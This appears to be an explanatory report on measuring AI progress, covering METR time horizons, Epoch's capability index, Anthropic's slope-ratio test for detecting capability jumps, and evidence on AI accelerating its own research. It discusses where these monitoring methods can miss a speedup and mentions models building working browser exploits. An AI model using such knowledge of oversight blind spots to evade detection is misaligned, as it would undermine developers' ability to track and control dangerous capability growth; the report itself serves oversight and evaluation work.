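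The figures for how long humans take are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, and relied on estimates for the others. Having several professionals spend days on the same task is expensive and slow, particularly if some of them fail.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but it has to estimate more of the task lengths, so the new horizons may be less precise than the old ones were for weaker models.

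### Doubling times

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Kwa and colleagues, who estimated the seven-month doubling time, noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. Both fall between METR's older and newer estimates.

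| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, as reported by Metavert | After 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times |

After two years, a one-hour horizon becomes about 11 hours at the seven-month pace and about 50 hours at the 129-day pace. The 95% interval for the newer estimate corresponds to 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about 10-fold a year, near the top of that range, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't once it is a large part.

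The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal differences between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

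If METR overestimated how long every task takes humans by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. That could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

Nguyen and Fithian found an error that depends on task length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, this was roughly true for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are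 tenfold gains.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. The best models therefore crossed the flat stretch around when progress seemed to speed up, so some of the apparent speedup in 2024 could come from the tasks. The flat stretch can't explain the fast doubling during 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

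Individual models can surprise forecasters even when the trend is solid. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the leading time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as an optimistic figure. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the model that had set the five-hour mark. Those two models alone imply a doubling time of two months, but METR's intervals are far too wide for two models to establish a new pace.

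### Testing for a speedup

Epoch has looked for a change of pace in two main ways. In one, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models at each date and used a computer to find where the lines should meet, which was April 2024. Before then, the best score rose by 0.352 a year in the units of their paper, and afterward by 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast. On the scale of Epoch's public index, the pace rose from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 16.

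Epoch AI also describes this result as a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and reports a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon from October 2024. The index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures should show similar accelerations. Both show that progress sped up in 2024, but by different amounts.

Ho and colleagues tested how reliable such a result is by applying their method to simulated data. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also falsely detected a speedup in an average of 38% of the simulations that had none, and in 54% under some conditions. If there is a 20% chance that the pace has really doubled, and the method always detects a doubling, then a detected speedup has only about a 40% chance of being real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide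 what to investigate further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares curves by how well they predict results that the researchers held back. This is a more demanding test than fit to past data, because a curve with more adjustable parts always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself. For example, a quadratic becomes a straight line when its curvature is zero, so its best fit can't be worse than the line's. Choosing whichever curve fits best would therefore favor the ones that bend upward.

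For the index, the researchers fitted eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They used each curve to predict the next six months of scores and recorded how far off it was. Then they added one more model to the starting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the smallest average squared error. Squaring the errors made one large error count more than several small ones.

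They also dropped data points to see whether the winner changed, and selected the models in four ways. One of these filled in the days between releases, since a company could otherwise seem to improve faster just by releasing models more often. The main conclusions held under all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup since 2023: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a new index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did almost as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. The difference matters a great deal for planning safeguards, because two straight lines mean that the pace rose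 once and then held steady, while an upward-bending curve such as a hyperbola means that it is still rising.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to reveal a change.

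The three positive results are less independent than they look, because all of them rely heavily on programming or mathematics, and FrontierMath is part of both the general index and the mathematics index. Epoch also chose to separate reasoning models from ordinary ones after it was already known that reasoning models had done well. Still, the forecasting test is much stronger evidence than a trend line fitted to the same data that suggested the trend.

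### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks questions about acceleration may have no good answer, because nobody has a unit of AI capability that always stands for the same amount. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same step at any temperature, a benchmark point might be a trivial gain or a huge one, depending on where it falls. Epoch says a 10-point rise in its index should in theory be equally impressive at any level, but that follows from the logistic formula and nobody can check it independently.

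If a model family's time horizons were 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, each gain would be larger than the last in hours, but the pace would be constant at one doubling per year. A third scale could make the same progress look like a slowdown, even though all three would rank the models in the same order.

This is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast" that don't specify a scale. It is less of a problem for safety uses, because a developer can estimate lead time from any scale that ranks models correctly and has followed a regular trend. Epoch's forecasting test checks for such a trend, although it predicts index scores rather than when dangerous abilities will arrive.

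### Frontier scores in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174 on the public index, five points more than the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. The score was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is "just one data point." By the time Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later that month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, both models were at the top of the index.

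GPT-4 scored about 126 in the December 2025 version of the index, so the best models gained roughly 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They gained another 24 in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133.

These index scores allow a tentative estimate of time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, Fable 5.2 would be almost five doublings ahead of GPT-5, with a horizon of about 64 hours. Ho and colleagues' more exact formula gives about 94 hours. However, they fitted the formula to much weaker models, and METR's older tasks were too short to confirm either number.

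Other evidence points to faster recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, with internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

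### Progress on tasks with checkable answers

Both public measures favor tasks that a computer can score. A program can run code or check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't easily judge whether a research project was worth doing. Reinforcement learning also works best with automatic scoring, so companies can train models most effectively on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this concern about METR's original suite, in which a program could score every task, and Epoch raises it about the three measures that sped up.

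If this is right, the index and the time horizon could both be accurate and still exaggerate how fast AI is improving at work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, while people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR warns against that reading. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be something a colleague would refuse to use, and the models' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

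In its November 2026 update, METR tried to measure some of what is missing. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Hong similarly tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

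These results measure the level of ability, not how fast it is rising. Models could be poor at judgment and still be improving at it as quickly as at coding. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though horizons were much longer in some than in others. To learn whether judgment is improving more slowly, evaluators would have to give the same open-ended tasks to several generations of models and have people grade the results consistently, which is slow and expensive.

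The objection also matters more for some dangers than for others. Hacking has a checkable answer, because an attack either works or it doesn't. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It had no human help and started from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Progress on automatically scored tasks is probably a fair guide to abilities like this one. In AI research, a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a model's loss falls, but choosing the next experiment takes the kind of judgment that METR's new tasks have only begun to test.

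## How does a developer detect a jump in its own models?

A developer can look for a jump using evidence that outsiders don't have, including private benchmarks and results for unreleased models. Since April 2026, Anthropic has done this with a slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement on a capability index divided by the earlier rate. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. The first result, for Claude Mythos Preview, was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on how Anthropic calculated it. Results for later models suggest that Mythos Preview was a single large step and that progress then returned to roughly its earlier pace.

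### Why scores on single tasks weren't enough

Anthropic used to rule out a large speedup of AI research by showing that its models failed a set of automated research tasks. By April, recent models had passed the human benchmarks on almost all of these tasks, according to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's test results.

Results on any one task also change for reasons largely unrelated to general ability. In one task, the model tries to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Claude Opus 4.5 made it 252 times faster, the newer Opus 4.6 only 190 times, and Mythos Preview 399 times. But when Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with experimental software around it, the model reached 427 times, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard software. In another task, the model speeds up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered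 in June that past results had depended partly on which type of processor each run happened to get. An index that combines many benchmarks is less affected by such differences.

### How the slope-ratio test works

Anthropic built its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), using Epoch's published method, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. The April version used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public results to the private ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. A model's score is also less certain the fewer benchmarks it has been tested on.

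Very few of the 300 models are used to fit the trend. Anthropic tests each of its models in several configurations, for example with and without written reasoning, and keeps only the highest score. It then leaves out any model that didn't beat the company's previous best. Eight models remained when it fitted the trend up to Opus 4.6, the last frontier model before Mythos Preview. The company argues that the old trend was steady enough for a real departure to show up even with so few points.

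To calculate the ratio, Anthropic chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint. It fits one straight line to the scores before that point and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. Anthropic repeats the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one, whereas Ho and colleagues had a computer find the best breakpoint in their data.

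Anthropic calculates a 95% interval for each score by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval measures how much a score depends on which of the available benchmarks are included, but not whether the whole collection favors the skills Anthropic happens to track. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty. Mythos Preview's interval was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

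The company also checked whether the ratio held up when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It then refitted the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This second check matters because the newest model is always at the end of the line, where there are the fewest hard benchmarks, and a flawed method could find a jump there every time.

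Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable when it removed data, but concludes in the same card that the size of the bend varied significantly as it changed the data and method. The evidence that the trend bent upward is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

### Why the breakpoint matters

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, lists the slopes behind the published range. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. The early slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the later slopes. The later line for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint covers just two models, which Anthropic announced two months apart.

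Some simple algebra explains why this happens. Suppose the old trend rises by b points a year and a new model lands d points above it. If the breakpoint is t years before the new model, the later line has to climb b × t points to keep up with the old trend and another d points to reach the model. Dividing by t gives its slope, and dividing again by b gives

slope ratio = 1 + d / (b × t).

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend. The table below uses those two numbers, but it is only an illustration because it assumes that the earlier models lay exactly on the old line and that the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model.

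| Breakpoint before the new model | Slope of the later line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 points a year | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 points a year | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 22.3 points a year | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 19.4 points a year | 1.4 |

The new model has the same score in every row, but a headline could describe that result as AI progress becoming 3.6 times as fast or as speeding up by 40%.

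In the illustration, the ratio falls steadily as the breakpoint moves back in time. Anthropic's real ratios don't quite do this. The third breakpoint, at the still earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives 2.0, slightly higher than the ratio for Opus 4.5, so the earlier models must have been scattered around the line. The estimate of the old pace is also uncertain, as it was about 15.7 points a year in one card and 13.6 in the next.

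A simpler way to express the jump, which doesn't require a breakpoint, is to divide the 5.8 points by the old pace of 13.6 points a year. This puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the old trend. But even if the old trend line were exactly right, the interval that Anthropic later gave for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview would allow a lead of roughly three to nine months.

### A single jump or a faster pace

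When Mythos Preview came out, nobody could tell from the index whether the pace of progress had changed. The model might have been a one-time jump, with later models improving at the old pace from a higher starting point, or it might have been the start of a faster trend. If a dangerous level of ability was two years away on the old trend, a one-time jump of 5.8 points would leave about 19 months for safety work, while a lasting doubling of the pace would leave 12 months.

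Later models can show whether this was a one-time jump or a doubling of the pace. After a one-time jump, they should stay about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview. If the pace had doubled, the gap would grow by 13.6 points a year, or a little over one point a month.

The slope ratio should also fall after a one-time jump. Suppose the breakpoint stays at Opus 4.6, and Anthropic releases two more frontier models, two and five months after Mythos Preview, that are also 5.8 points above the old line. Under the assumptions of the table, the best-fitting later line would give a ratio of 3.6 after Mythos Preview, 2.5 after the next model and 2.0 after the one following it. A high ratio right after a release is therefore weak evidence by itself of lasting faster growth, and evaluators should pay more attention to whether the ratio stays high as more models are released.

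Anthropic published these results over the following months:

| Model | System card (2026) | Result on the AECI | Slope ratio | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 5.8 points above the old line | 1.86 to 4.3 | Progress bent upward because of human research |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.0 point above the old line | Unchanged | On the old trend |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 155.5 | Unchanged | Does not advance the frontier |
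| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | No new figure | No further acceleration |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Unchanged | No further change, though "not conclusive" |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | No new figure | Mythos Preview was a one-time jump |

The table lists the ratio as "unchanged" for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because both scored below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's rule therefore excluded them from the calculation. The result for Opus 4.8 was also less certain than usual because Anthropic used 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Anthropic similarly reported on June 30 that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its frontier.

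Opus 4.7 was only about a point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it, so Anthropic's models had not all jumped ahead. But Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that the stronger model could have contributed little to its development. We therefore can't use it to judge whether Mythos Preview would speed up the research that came next.

Mythos 5, the first model to beat Mythos Preview on the index, was a better test. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reasoned that if gains from one model had been feeding into the next, Mythos 5 should have been farther above the old trend line than its predecessor, but it was about the same distance above. In September, after Mythos 5.1 continued the pattern, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend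 line upward."

The published scores support this. In the June version of the index, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview, whose system card had come out nine weeks earlier, a pace of about 14 points a year. In the September version, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after twelve weeks, or about 11 points a year. Together, the two models gained 4.9 points in just under five months. The old pace would have produced about 5.5 points in that time, and a doubled pace about 11.

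The evidence is still weaker than those calculations suggest. If the pace had doubled in June, Mythos 5.1 would have scored about 165.7, which is well inside its interval. Scores also shift when Anthropic adds data and recalculates the index. Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, although the model had not changed. That drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the old pace, so comparisons between models are only safe within the same version of the index.

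Another weakness is that when the trend has only about ten points, the slope can depend heavily on which models count as frontier models. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, even though it had the highest score the company had ever measured, because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be statistically meaningful. In September, however, the company referred to Opus 5 as its previous frontier. Including it would, if anything, have lowered the ratio, so the decision did not hide an acceleration, but it would be better to settle the rule for which models count in advance.

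It would also help if Anthropic updated the April ratio. In June the company said that Mythos 5 entered the analysis as a new frontier point, but it described only how far the model was above the old line. Readers who want to know whether the ratio has fallen since April have to work it out from the individual scores, as above.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, to be as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research or slightly better. It again reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

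### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

Mythos Preview was clearly above trend on Anthropic's index, but not in some outside estimates. Todd reports that Epoch had not yet given the model an official score on its public index, but that outsiders' estimates put it on the trend that began in 2024.

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the public estimates are wrong, since they had to rely on whatever results Anthropic chose to publish. Mythos Preview may also be unusually good at the skills that Anthropic's private benchmarks cover, as a company tends to write benchmarks for abilities it wants to improve, and then to improve them. In that case the gain would be real, but it would be more in the skills Anthropic prioritizes than in general ability. Anthropic acknowledges that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

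Some of the most striking individual results also overstated the change. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish TLO, a cyber range where the model has to break into a simulated network in a sequence of 32 steps. It completed all 32 in at least one of ten attempts, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing. As with other long tasks, counting only complete successes made a modest improvement look like a new ability.

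On other tests the gap was larger. Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn these into working attacks, and Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it still did better when Anthropic removed both from the test. Overall, it could turn four different bugs into working attacks, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The model seems to have been a large step forward by more than one measure, at least in cybersecurity.

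### What caused it

Anthropic attributes the jump to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information. The interviews are reasonable evidence about these advances, but people can be poor judges of how much a tool has helped them, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

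Another suggestion is that Mythos Preview came from a larger training run. Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, and leaked information described the model as part of a new class larger than the Opus models. This would fit a one-time jump well, because a company gains from the extra size once, when it first trains a larger class of model, and its models then improve at the usual rate until it moves up another class. It would also explain why Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old line.

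But size alone may not explain the jump. Even a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have been roughly in line with the industry's long-term growth in computation, so it would stand out only if Anthropic's earlier runs had been below that trend. The company hasn't published the figures needed to check this. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to be above the old line, at about the same level as Mythos 5, so whatever had produced the jump was by then no longer limited to the Mythos class. The two explanations are also compatible, because making a much larger training run work takes a lot of research.

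The cause of a jump affects what to expect next. If the jump came from moving to a larger class of model, the developer would know when another was likely, because it has to plan and pay for the training run in advance. Jumps from research insights are much harder to predict. If AI did the work behind the jump, better models could produce further jumps, which is the possibility Anthropic most wants to detect.

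The slope ratio can't settle this by itself, partly because it measures the results of past research. A rise in the trend at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building that model, including any help from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview on research could appear only in its successors. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5, it accordingly asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model and whether using the finished model would do so now.

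### What a steady slope can hide

Anthropic mainly uses the index to rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up its models' improvement. The company reasons that this can't be happening if the models are not improving faster overall. If they are, it has to investigate whether AI is the cause, since more staff, more computation or better tools could have the same effect.

This reasoning assumes that the other sources of progress are holding steady. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that its staff's use of recent AI models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If so, progress would have slowed without AI, perhaps because the easier improvements had run out. A flat slope ratio is good evidence that the overall pace hasn't increased, but it can't show that AI is contributing little, because a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research while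 its pace stayed the same.

The index can also miss a jump in one skill, because it averages over so many. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested the model on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR considered the result consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills that matter for AI research, though it thought the model's training might have focused on similar tasks. On the AECI, Mythos 5.1 scored about 1.3 points above Opus 5 and showed no new acceleration. METR also found the model still below expert level on tasks that required judgment, so the narrow gain may not have made it a much better researcher.

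For this reason, Anthropic also watches how its own staff use a model. If Opus 5 had been a bigger practical advance than its small lead on the index suggested, employees would probably have adopted it quickly. Anthropic found no sudden change in its measures of AI-assisted research when the model arrived. This kind of evidence is hard to fake and doesn't saturate, but it comes late because people must already be using the model. Anthropic admits that its internal indicators lag and that it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration from them.

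Outsiders can apply the slope-ratio test to other companies, since Epoch's index includes models from all the major developers and Anthropic notes that anyone can reproduce the method from public scores. They would have to wait until the developer released a model or at least published its results, and they would have no private benchmarks. If the outside estimates for Mythos Preview are right, this version of the test would have missed the one jump Anthropic has reported so far.

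## How much of the recent speedup comes from AI doing the research?

After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR guessed that AI is behind about 80% of the company's current acceleration, a rough doubling of its pace since October 2025. Some public evidence supports the doubling, but much less supports the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. To check that figure, outsiders have to use test results, staff surveys and counts of code, none of which directly measures the speed of research.

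### Why the cause matters

A company can speed up its research by hiring people or buying chips. Both take money and planning, and the pace stops rising when the company stops adding them. Automating AI research could work differently, because a better model is also a better tool for making the next one. This feedback loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement.

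Suppose a developer doubles its pace, so that a step of progress that used to take a year now takes six months. If the speedup came from a one-time expansion of staff, the developer will complete four steps in the next two years. If each step takes 20% less time than the last because newer models do more of the work, it will complete seven. If each takes 20% more time because the remaining improvements are harder to find, it will complete three. A capability index would show the same initial doubling in all three cases, but a safety team would have very different amounts of time to keep up.

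Anthropic's policy also treats the cause as important. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration applies only if AI could plausibly have produced the speedup.

### Why twice the code isn't twice the progress

A hypothetical research project takes ten days without AI. The researcher spends five days writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and two choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

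| Change | Coding | Running experiments | Choosing and interpreting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Coding twice as fast | 2.5 days | 3 days | 2 days | 7.5 days | 1.3 |
| All human work twice as fast | 2.5 days | 3 days | 1 day | 6.5 days | 1.5 |
| Coding ten times as fast | 0.5 days | 3 days | 2 days | 5.5 days | 1.8 |
| All human work 3.5 times as fast | 1.4 days | 3 days | 0.6 days | 5 days | 2 |

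Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Coding is half of this project, so even instant coding could at most double its speed.

Anthropic has run into the same limit. According to *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 account of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

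The table is too strict in one respect, because researchers can work on a second project while an experiment runs, or write extra code so that each experiment needs less compute. Greenblatt has suggested a more flexible rule, in which the speed of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Doubling researchers' speed would then make research about 1.5 times as fast, which is close to the table's figure.

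When research becomes 1.5 times as fast, models improve by a smaller factor. Research produces better methods, but models also improve because developers train them with more computation, and AI coding tools don't make chips arrive sooner. If methods and computation normally contribute equally, and only methods speed up, models improve about 1.2 times as fast. In this simple calculation, doubling every researcher's productivity adds less than a quarter to the pace of progress.

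### Research tasks that models have outgrown

The clearest internal evidence comes from tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

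Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real training speedup, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more useful, though the type of processor affected some of the results. A model that easily beats people at this task has sped up one part of research, but the test doesn't measure how much of a researcher's week that part used to take.

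In April 2026, Anthropic published a less restricted test. AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%.

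The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and cost about $18,000. People still had to choose the problem and write the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Even so, a project that runs at that cost with little supervision is a real addition to a company's research.

Anthropic also tried to measure the models' judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where an employee had taken a detour. It then showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's choice better than the employee's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

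Those comparisons all came from moments when the person had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win half of all comparisons only if the person had gone wrong in about two thirds of them. Few good researchers are likely to be wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% is still worth tracking because it suggests that models are getting better at proposing next steps, a skill that automatically scored tasks mostly leave out.

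### Surveys of staff

A company could ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

It is hard to know what respondents meant by "four times." Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* spells out one demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. The article calls a speedup that large very unlikely. Someone who gets four times as many scripts written in a day could honestly answer "four" while falling far short of that standard.

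Anthropic also ran a survey about Mythos Preview with only 18 respondents, so one changed answer moves the result by almost six percentage points. Even if Anthropic had chosen the respondents at random and all 18 had agreed on a question, about 15% of the staff could still have held the opposite view.

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

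METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it could do all of it. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR noted in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case still relied substantially on non-public evidence.

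METR had reason to distrust such answers from its own randomized trial in early 2025, which let open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated the benefit by the same factor, the fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold.

There is no particular reason to expect the same factor at Anthropic, where staff use AI tools all day. The developers in the trial used much weaker models, and some were new to the tools. But the trial does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The rise from 4 to 12 probably reflects some real improvement, though nobody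 has run a trial to measure how much.

### What the code figures show

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before the company launched its Claude Code tool in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. This share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. A company could let AI write all its code and move no faster if people spent the time they saved on checking it.

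Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra work was also work that nobody would have done before. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they were postponed maintenance, so the four-year estimate doesn't show how much AI sped up research.

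Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much research output would grow if the amount of code grew eightfold. He assumed that output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, because researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa gets a figure near 2.8 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and only a speedup of perhaps 23 times per hour of coding could explain so much extra code. They would then have much more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of a little over four times per hour would be enough to explain the extra code.

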